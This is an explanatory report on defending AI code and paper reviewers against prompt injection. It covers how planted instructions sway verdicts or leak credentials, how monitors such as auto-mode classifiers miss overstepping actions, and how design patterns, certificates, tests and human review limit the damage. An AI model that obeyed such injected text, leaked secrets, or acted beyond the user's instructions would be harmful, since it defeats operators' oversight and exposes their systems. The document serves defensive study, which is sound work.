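The effect of an injection's position is also hard to predict. Position made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Wanjura and colleagues found that injections at the end of a paper had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, while Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the end was the most effective position with Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who tested only one position could easily miss one that works.

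Only Zhou and colleagues repeatedly revised an injection in response to the reviewer's verdicts, and they stopped after three rounds. Every model they tested dates from 2025 or earlier. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from fixed attacks, so they may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

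## What can be guaranteed by design outside the model

Test results like these depend on the model, the material and the attack, so an operator can't rely on them as a guarantee. The ordinary software around the model is more likely to provide one, because it follows the same rules however persuasive a submission is.

### Limiting what the reviewer can do

Suppose the software company runs its reviewer on a machine that has no network connection, holds no passwords or customer data, and gives the reviewer no way to change files. A small program reads the reviewer's answer and passes the change on if the answer is "approve". If the answer is anything else, or if none arrives within ten minutes, the program holds the change. Even if an injection took complete control of the model, it could only affect whether the program passes the change on or holds it, so the worst result would be a wrong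 verdict.

This guarantee holds for any model under two conditions. The company has to start every review from a clean state, because text left over from one submission could affect the next review. It also has to treat written comments as an output, because a reviewer that publishes comments can repeat anything it has read. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the verdict, so the harm from a wrong approval depends on what the company's software does with it.

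Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, limits its code reviewer, serge, in similar ways. Serge takes its review rules from the project's default branch (the main version of the code), not from the proposed change, so a contributor who edits the rules file can't affect the review of that edit. While preparing the change for review, software also records every valid combination of file and line, and it drops any of the model's line comments that point elsewhere.

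| Limit in serge | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules come from the default branch | A change that rewrites the rules for its own review | Once someone accepts a change to the rules, it affects later reviews |
| Code checks comment positions | Comments on lines outside the change | Misleading comments on valid lines |
| Built-in file tools can only read, and only inside the project's folder | Edits to files and access to the rest of the machine | Access to the project's other files, apart from some hidden folders |
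| Helper tools receive no access tokens or keys | Leaks of those secrets through a helper tool | Mistakes in the tools themselves |
| The model can fetch pages only from huggingface.co | Contact with other websites | Injections on pages that other people publish there |

Serge's instructions also tell the model to report suspicious instructions in a change rather than follow them. This is hardening, and it can fail in the same ways as other hardening. The limits in the table depend on code, but they don't completely isolate the reviewer, because it still fetches pages and posts comments.

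### Separating planning from reading

Many operators want a system that also runs tests, merges code and notifies people. If a model chooses these actions after reading the submission, an injection can influence the choice.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, the reader, processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them and stores each of the reader's answers under a name such as $VAR2. The planner can then order the software to display $VAR2 without seeing its contents. The one exception is that the planner may see an answer once software has checked that it is on a fixed list of categories.

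Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection.

This design can still let an attacker choose who receives an email. The reader may extract an address from an untrusted message, and the planner may then tell the software to write to that address without seeing it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, adds a check for such cases. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the interpreter labels data by its origin and applies the operator's policies when the program calls a tool. A policy could, for example, forbid sending private files to an address that came from an untrusted message. The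 paper also warns that some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs among six patterns that share a principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

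| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of actions before it reads any data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer about its own document |
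| Dual model | A planner directs a reader that has no tools | Change what the reader returns |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

The software company could use the fifth pattern. Suppose it asks its system to handle change 4127. The planner sees the request and the number, but not the change, and writes this program:

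```
change = fetch(4127)
tests  = run_tests(change)
answer = reader("Does this change meet our rules?", change)
if tests == "pass" and answer == "approve":
    merge(change)
else:
    hold(change)
```

The reader may return only "approve" or "reject", and software treats anything else as "reject". Suppose a comment in the change tells the model to merge a different change as well, or to email someone the company's passwords. The program has no step that does either, and neither of the reader's two answers can add one. The contributor can't make the system skip the tests. (Since testing runs the contributor's code, the company has to do it on an isolated machine.)

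The design protects the program's sequence of actions, which can end only in a merge or a hold. But the contributor wants a merge, and an injection can still sway the reader, whose one-word answer helps decide the outcome. If injections succeed in swaying the reader 10 percent of the time, about five of the 50 attacks in a year will still produce the answer "approve", as many as before the company divided the system.

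Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit in their example of a résumé-screening system. A separate model scores each résumé, and the system then ranks the scores. A malicious résumé can raise its own score but can't lower anyone else's. This improves on giving one model all the résumés together, but a candidate who cheats may still take an interview from someone else.

These designs also make the system somewhat less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, reports that CaMeL was much more secure on the AgentDojo tasks than spotlighting, sandwiches or restricting the agent's tools, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The loss is likely to be greatest when a task's next step depends on what the model reads. For example, a reviewer may discover that a change affects the login system and need to look at three other files. A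 planner that never sees the change can't foresee this. The company could avoid most of the problem by giving the reader read-only access to the whole project, as serge does.

For coding agents, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is much stricter. The reader converts outside code into a formal description, which might limit names to 30 characters, and the agent sees only that description. A code reviewer can't work this way, because the description may leave out the code that contains the fault.

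The order of steps matters too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which states its definitions in a form that proof software can check, finds that limiting a system to one action protects it only if it takes that action before reading the untrusted text. A reviewing system can't do this with its approval, because it has to read the text first.

### Certificates for small changes

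A certificate would protect the reviewing model's answer itself against alterations within the certificate's limit. Most of the relevant research is on detectors that flag harmful requests to a chatbot, but the methods could in principle apply to any reviewer.

The simplest method is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The software gives the detector the full text, then the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. It flags the text if the detector flags any of these versions. One of them is the original request, so if the detector flags that request, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't hide it.

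With Llama 2 as the detector, the certificate covered 92 percent of harmful requests, which is the share that Llama 2 flagged without an attack. The method passed 97 percent of harmless requests. The guarantee does not cover harmless requests, so an attacker could still get one flagged.

The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can add text anywhere other than the end. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a limit of 20 added tokens, additions at the end require 21 checks. One block inserted anywhere requires about 20,000, and 20 tokens scattered through the text require more than 10^41. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) adds that the certificate does not apply when no shortened version matches the original harmful request, which can happen when an attack runs through the whole text.

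The software company could apply this method by rejecting a change whenever its reviewer rejects any version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end. Adding 20 tokens to the end of a rejected change could then never win approval. But a program often stops working when its last few tokens are missing, so the method would reject many good changes. It would also reject a faulty change that a contributor had fixed by adding one short line at the end.

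Randomized smoothing, the basis of SmoothLLM, handles changes anywhere in the text. One version masks each token with probability β in many copies of a document and records the share of copies that the detector flags. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a masked copy looks the same as before whenever the mask hides all d of them, which happens with probability β^d. For the remaining copies, the proof assumes the worst. This gives:

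share flagged after the attack ≥ share flagged before the attack − (1 − β^d)

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this bound and a similar one for random replacements. In the main tests, β was 10 percent. With two replaced tokens, 1 − β^d is 99 percent, so the bound can't guarantee that the detector will flag more than 1 percent of the copies. The team therefore counted a request as harmful if the detector flagged more than about one copy in 22,000. On 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of two replaced tokens. When the team recalculated some of its results with a threshold of 10 or 50 percent, the average fell to zero.

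Each certificate also needed a million masked copies. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per copy, the company would pay $1,000 to certify one verdict.

Such a low threshold would suit few reviewers, because a single stray rejection among thousands of copies would cause a good paper to be rejected. If a journal instead follows the majority verdict across the copies, β^d must be above one half, even when the reviewer gives the same verdict on every copy of the original. The software then has to mask more than half of the paper to protect against one replaced token, and more than 93 percent to protect against ten. No reviewer could judge a paper from the remaining 7 percent.

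The verdict on a short request often should change after two or three tokens are replaced, which limits how many replacements a certificate can cover. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone would have to replace before a request stopped being harmful. For short requests, the two-token certificates came close to that limit, but in longer texts the certificates fell much further short of it.

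A paper also contains figures, and an attacker could alter both the text and the images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for text and images don't guarantee robustness when both are altered. It presents a joint certificate, tested on filters for harmful combinations of text and images.

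Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for the verdict of a paper reviewer or a judge model. Jawad and colleagues' certified detectors have only a statistical guarantee. *MELON* (2025) offers a worst-case guarantee for a detector that combines several neutral requests. But MELON did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, so the word "provable" in its title doesn't remove the need to check what the proof assumes.

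### Voting over independent sources

Voting can tolerate much larger alterations, provided that the attacker controls only some of the sources. Suppose the company wants to know whether a software library is safe to use and finds nine independent assessments. A model reads each one separately and votes yes or no, and ordinary code counts the votes. Without an attack, all nine votes would be yes. If an attacker controls at most four of the assessments, the other five votes are still yes, so yes wins by at least five to four. This holds no matter what the corrupted assessments contain or how readily the model follows instructions.

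If the vote would be a to b without an attack, corrupting k sources can move at most k votes to the other side. The result is therefore safe if:

a − b > 2k

A nine-to-nothing vote meets this condition for four corrupted sources, since 9 is greater than 8. A seven-to-two vote meets it for at most two.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed a method of this kind for systems that answer questions from passages found by a search. Their system, RobustRAG, has a model answer from each small group of passages separately, then combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. Most of their tests allowed one malicious passage in ten. On one set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary system. For 38 percent of the questions,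 the team could prove the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote.

Xiang and colleagues point out that no method can work unless the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones. A submitted paper fails this condition because one author, or one team, wrote all of it. A journal could split the paper into nine parts and have a model vote on each, but the author controls all nine, so all nine could be malicious. Splitting would also hide faults that a reader can find only by comparing the method with the results. Having nine different models read the whole paper doesn't help with the proof either, because they would all read text from the same source, and nothing limits how many of them the author can sway.

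Voting is more useful for checking a submission's claims about the outside world, such as prior approval, if independent sources can confirm them. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) tests a system that requires corroboration before an agent can act. Where corroborating sources existed, the system allowed no unsafe action, even when the model had followed an injected instruction. But such sources were scarce, and the study did not test the system against a fully adaptive attacker. A claim that new code is correct will rarely have a second source to confirm it.

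A similar condition applies to reviewers that remember earlier submissions. *SMSR* (2026) gives a certificate for agents with a lasting memory, but assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. A contributor who submits many changes or opens many accounts might exceed that number.

### Checks that no text can persuade

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine defense configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, such as an access token, and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and revised its approach after each one. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.9 or more as critical.

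| Defense | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Screening of the input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy in the prompt | Round 247 |
| Sandwich | Round 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds, and no minor leaks |
| Everything combined | None in 500 rounds, and no minor leaks |

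The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the model's confidential instructions, including the secrets. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations with this filter three times each, and none of the 15,000 attacks produced a measured leak. They explain that no prompt can "persuade" code that compares strings. The results also show that a short test can mislead, since the sandwich defense leaked only minor fragments in the first 25 rounds.

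The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both looked for exact text from the instructions. The filter therefore blocked nearly everything the scoring program could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret the model had reworded or encoded. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

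*AgentSecBench* (2026) states the underlying guarantee. If software removes a known string from everything the model reads, the model can output that string only by chance, which is very unlikely for a long random password. If software also rejects any output containing the string, the string can't get out in that form.

This works because the operator knows the secret in advance and code can recognize it. Code can't recognize a wrong verdict in the same way, because "approve" is the same word whether the reviewer judged the change correctly or followed an injection. A filter on the output can therefore check the verdict's format but not whether the verdict is correct.

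Catching a wrong approval requires code that checks the submission itself. A test runs the changed program and compares the result with the expected one. A comment claiming that the code is safe has no effect on that comparison. The company should take its tests from the default branch, as serge does with its rules, and record the results where the contributor's code can't reach them. If a project keeps a test for every security hole it fixes, changes like those in SEVRA-BENCH would fail those tests, whatever their descriptions said.

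A scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns is equally hard to manipulate with prompt injection, but it finds only the patterns someone has programmed it to detect. The scanner in Sidot's experiment missed the harmful code.

Suppose tests and scanners stop 30 of the company's 50 bad changes in a year, and the software merges only changes that pass. At most 20 bad changes can get through, even if an injection makes the reviewer approve everything. If attackers sway the reviewer 10 percent of the time, the tests and scanners reduce the expected number that get through from five to two, provided these checks and the reviewer fail independently.

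The limit of 20 describes one year's attacks and may not hold the next year, because a contributor with the same scanner can revise a change until it passes. A rule about something that software can determine exactly is more dependable. For example, the company could refuse to merge any change to its payment files without a person's approval. The software enforces this by comparing file names, so nothing the contributor writes in the change can override the rule.

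A journal has fewer checks like this. Software can recompute some of a paper's statistics or rerun code the authors supply, but it can't determine whether the experiments support the paper's main claim.

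## The residual risk that organizations must accept

Tests, scanners and fixed rules stop some attacks regardless of what the reviewing model does, but others will still get through. The residual risk is the likelihood of those failures and the harm they would do, and an organization has to accept it to use the reviewer at all. It can keep that risk small by first designing the system to prevent as many losses as possible.

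### Which losses design can remove

Prompt injection and the defenses against it can cause four kinds of loss.

| Loss | What design can do | What remains | Who should accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | Reduce it | Any verdict that depends on the submission can be wrong | Whoever answers for the decision, such as a journal's editor |
| Unauthorized action | Remove it, by giving the reviewer no way to act | Faults in the software that enforces the limit | The head of security |
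| Leaked secret | Remove it, for secrets the reviewer never receives | The submission itself, if it is confidential | The owner of the data |
| Review blocked by false alarms | Reduce it | Good work that waits or gets rejected | The manager of the review process |

In the NCSC's advice of December 2025, David C writes that risk owners, as well as security teams, need to know that prompt injection will remain and that no product can fully remove it. The risk should therefore be accepted by someone who answers for the loss and has the authority to switch the reviewer off, not by the installing engineer alone. In peer review, readers and competing authors never agreed to bear the loss, so a journal should at least tell them that it uses a model.

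False alarms can also lead to losses, because people stop using a defense that interrupts them too often. OpenAI therefore accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms.

The Comment and Control disclosure of April 2026 described credential leaks that a different design could have prevented. Researchers showed that automated tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which held credentials while reading text from outsiders, could leak them. The companies paid the researchers bug bounties. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its security reviewer is not hardened against prompt injection and that operators should use it only on changes they trust.

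That warning leaves the risk with the operator. A project that wants a model to check strangers' code can't follow the warning, because that code is untrusted. The project could instead keep the credentials out of the reviewer's reach. A reviewer needs a key to contact its model and perhaps another to post comments, but separate software can hold both.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't read the software company's passwords or merge code, so a model that reads a stranger's change shouldn't be able to do either. If the rule is applied strictly, the company also can't merge a stranger's change on the model's approval alone.

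### What official bodies and developers promise

David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes lists of the main software security risks, similarly says in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that it is unclear whether any prevention method is foolproof, given the part chance plays in how models work. The conclusion is reasonable, but chance is a poor explanation for it, because a model with its randomness switched off may still follow a planted instruction every time.

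OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new edition advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although it would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. The low count could also mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them, so a company can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect.

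OpenAI's browser, Atlas, includes an agent that reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to give it specific tasks and to check its requests for confirmation carefully. The post describes a security update but gives no attack success rate, so users cannot tell from it how much risk remains. A spokesperson also declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

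OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model to approve or deny an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that in an artificial test of prompt injection it denied 99.3 percent of attempts to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2 percent when they included deletions and tampering with data, mostly, they say, because the additional actions weren't serious enough to block.

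Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Their testers misled it into approving some commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, also says the tool is not a deterministic guarantee and should complement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. OpenAI follows this advice by running its coding agent in a sandbox with restricted network access.

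Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped the user's instructions. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company tells users to stay aware of the residual risk and not to substitute auto mode for careful human review of critical systems.

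Some of Anthropic's staff have sounded more confident. Willison quotes Cat Wu as telling an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar as joking that the company should have called its August post "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted text and can send data out. Wu also made the more modest claim that the main risks are far lower than with an average human reviewer. Customers could not rely on any of these remarks as a commitment. Crosley reports that Anthropic's formal position does not include determined attacks built from individually harmless steps among those its classifier should catch.

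### People as the fallback

Wu's comparison matters because an organization that doesn't trust a model's verdict will usually ask a person to decide. Anthropic's figures suggest that human review can add very little protection.

Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and in August it reported 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they look harder at larger decisions, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another.

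Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company to work on code in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

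The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had been able to overrule auto mode, they might have let through 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. The real number could be much lower, because people would probably look more closely at a command once they knew a classifier had blocked it. OpenAI limits this risk in Auto-review by having the reviewer check an action again after a user overrides a denial. The reviewer sees the override but can still refuse the action.

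Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, so even fresh testers missed about five out of six.

The study may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Approving a command also differs from reading a code change or a paper. And the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, whereas real attackers would try to make their commands look routine, which could fool both people and classifiers more often.

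Anthropic has an interest in the result because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let its agent work longer without interruption. The study's second comparison used sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the first because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the system may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

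An organization can measure how often its own staff catch bad submissions, rather than rely on Anthropic's figures, by occasionally adding known bad ones to its review queue, with a safeguard against releasing them.

### What a wrong approval costs

The invented software company needs such a figure to estimate its losses. Suppose it faces m attacks a year, each with a chance p of winning the reviewer's approval. A person then catches a share h of the wrongly approved changes, and each one that gets through costs L on average. The expected yearly loss is:

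m × p × (1 − h) × L

The company faces 50 attacks a year. Suppose L is $20,000, and compare three ways of using the verdict.

If the reviewing model can only block changes, a person still checks every change it lets through, as carefully as if there were no model. Suppose that person catches 80 percent of the bad changes. If the model only advises, the person sees its approval first, checks a little less carefully and catches, say, 50 percent. If the model merges changes automatically, nobody checks the ones it approves.

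| Use of the verdict | Caught by a person | Loss at 20% attack success | Loss at 1% attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only block | 80% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Advises | 50% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Merges automatically | 0% | $200,000 | $10,000 |

Cutting the injection success rate from 20 to 1 percent reduces the loss more than changing how the company uses the reviewer. But the company can't be sure of that rate, whereas it can decide what the reviewer's verdict is allowed to do. If an attacker found an injection that always worked, the yearly loss would be $200,000 with a reviewer that can only block changes, $500,000 with one that advises and $1 million with one that merges. The company would lose the same $200,000 with no reviewing model. A reviewer that can only block can't increase the loss from bad changes as long as people don't review less carefully because of it, but it will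 delay some good changes.

These results depend heavily on how many bad changes the human reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss at 20 percent attack success would be $172,800 whether the reviewing model blocked changes or only advised. The company would then be paying for human review that hardly reduced its losses.

Human review also costs money. If a person spends 12 minutes on each of 10,000 changes a year at $75 an hour, the company pays $150,000. Letting the reviewing model merge changes, rather than only block them, would save that money but increase the expected loss by $160,000 if 20 percent of attacks succeeded and by $8,000 if 1 percent did. Automatic merging would be cheaper on average if fewer than about 19 percent of attacks succeeded.

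The average loss doesn't show whether a single loss could put the company out of business. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrongful approvals cost nothing and the other costs $2 million. The average is still $20,000, but with automatic merging, the chance of losing $2 million in a given year would be about 9.5 percent if 20 percent of attacks succeed and 0.5 percent if 1 percent succeed. A large company might accept a 0.5 percent chance, while a small one might not. Customers would also bear some of the damage, so a company that counted only its own losses would automate too readily.

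### When to revisit the decision

A decision to accept residual risk applies to a particular reviewer with particular permissions, tested against known kinds of attack. The organization should reconsider the decision when the reviewer, its permissions, or the known kinds of attack change.

An improved model can miss attacks that the earlier version caught. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. An operator should therefore repeat all its tests after an update, not only those the old version failed. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the operator also needs to run the tests on a schedule.

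Permissions can grow without anyone making a formal decision. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. An organization should regularly compare its reviewer's current permissions with those the responsible person agreed to.

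A new class of attack is a reason to reassess the accepted risk, because the old tests may contain nothing like it. The accepted success rate should already allow for new rewordings of known attacks. OpenAI updated Atlas after its automated attacker discovered a new class of injection. Smaller operators can watch for public disclosures and study their own records. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, because an attacker's early failures may be visible.

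### What the rules require

European law doesn't require perfect resistance to attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 9 expressly allows residual risk if the system's developer judges it acceptable.

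These duties apply only to certain uses. Systems that screen job applicants or grade students are generally high-risk, and so are some that help judges interpret facts and law. Ordinary code reviewers and journal paper reviewers are not on the list. The duties haven't taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

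Academic rules put more of the responsibility on the attacker. ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference treats hidden instructions to a reviewing model as misconduct. It also holds referees responsible for the reviews they submit, even if the model was manipulated.

Such rules can deter attackers whom someone can identify, as the retraction and the fined lawyers in Brazil show. Suppose an author gains B if an injection works, which has probability p, and loses F if someone discovers it, which has probability d. An author who weighs only these consequences will not try if:

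d × F > p × B

If the penalty is five times as bad as an acceptance is good, and injections work 20 percent of the time, the journal has to discover more than 4 percent of them to deter them. If hardening reduces the success rate to 1 percent, discovering more than one in 500 is enough. Hardening therefore makes deterrence easier, even though it doesn't stop every attack. A journal can search files for invisible text with ordinary software, and anyone can still find hidden text in a published paper years later.

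Deterrence is weaker for the software company, because unknown contributors can open new accounts. The company could require contributors to verify their identity before their changes reach the reviewer, but this would turn away some honest contributors. Penalties also do little against reworded abstracts, because the finished paper contains nothing that proves manipulation.
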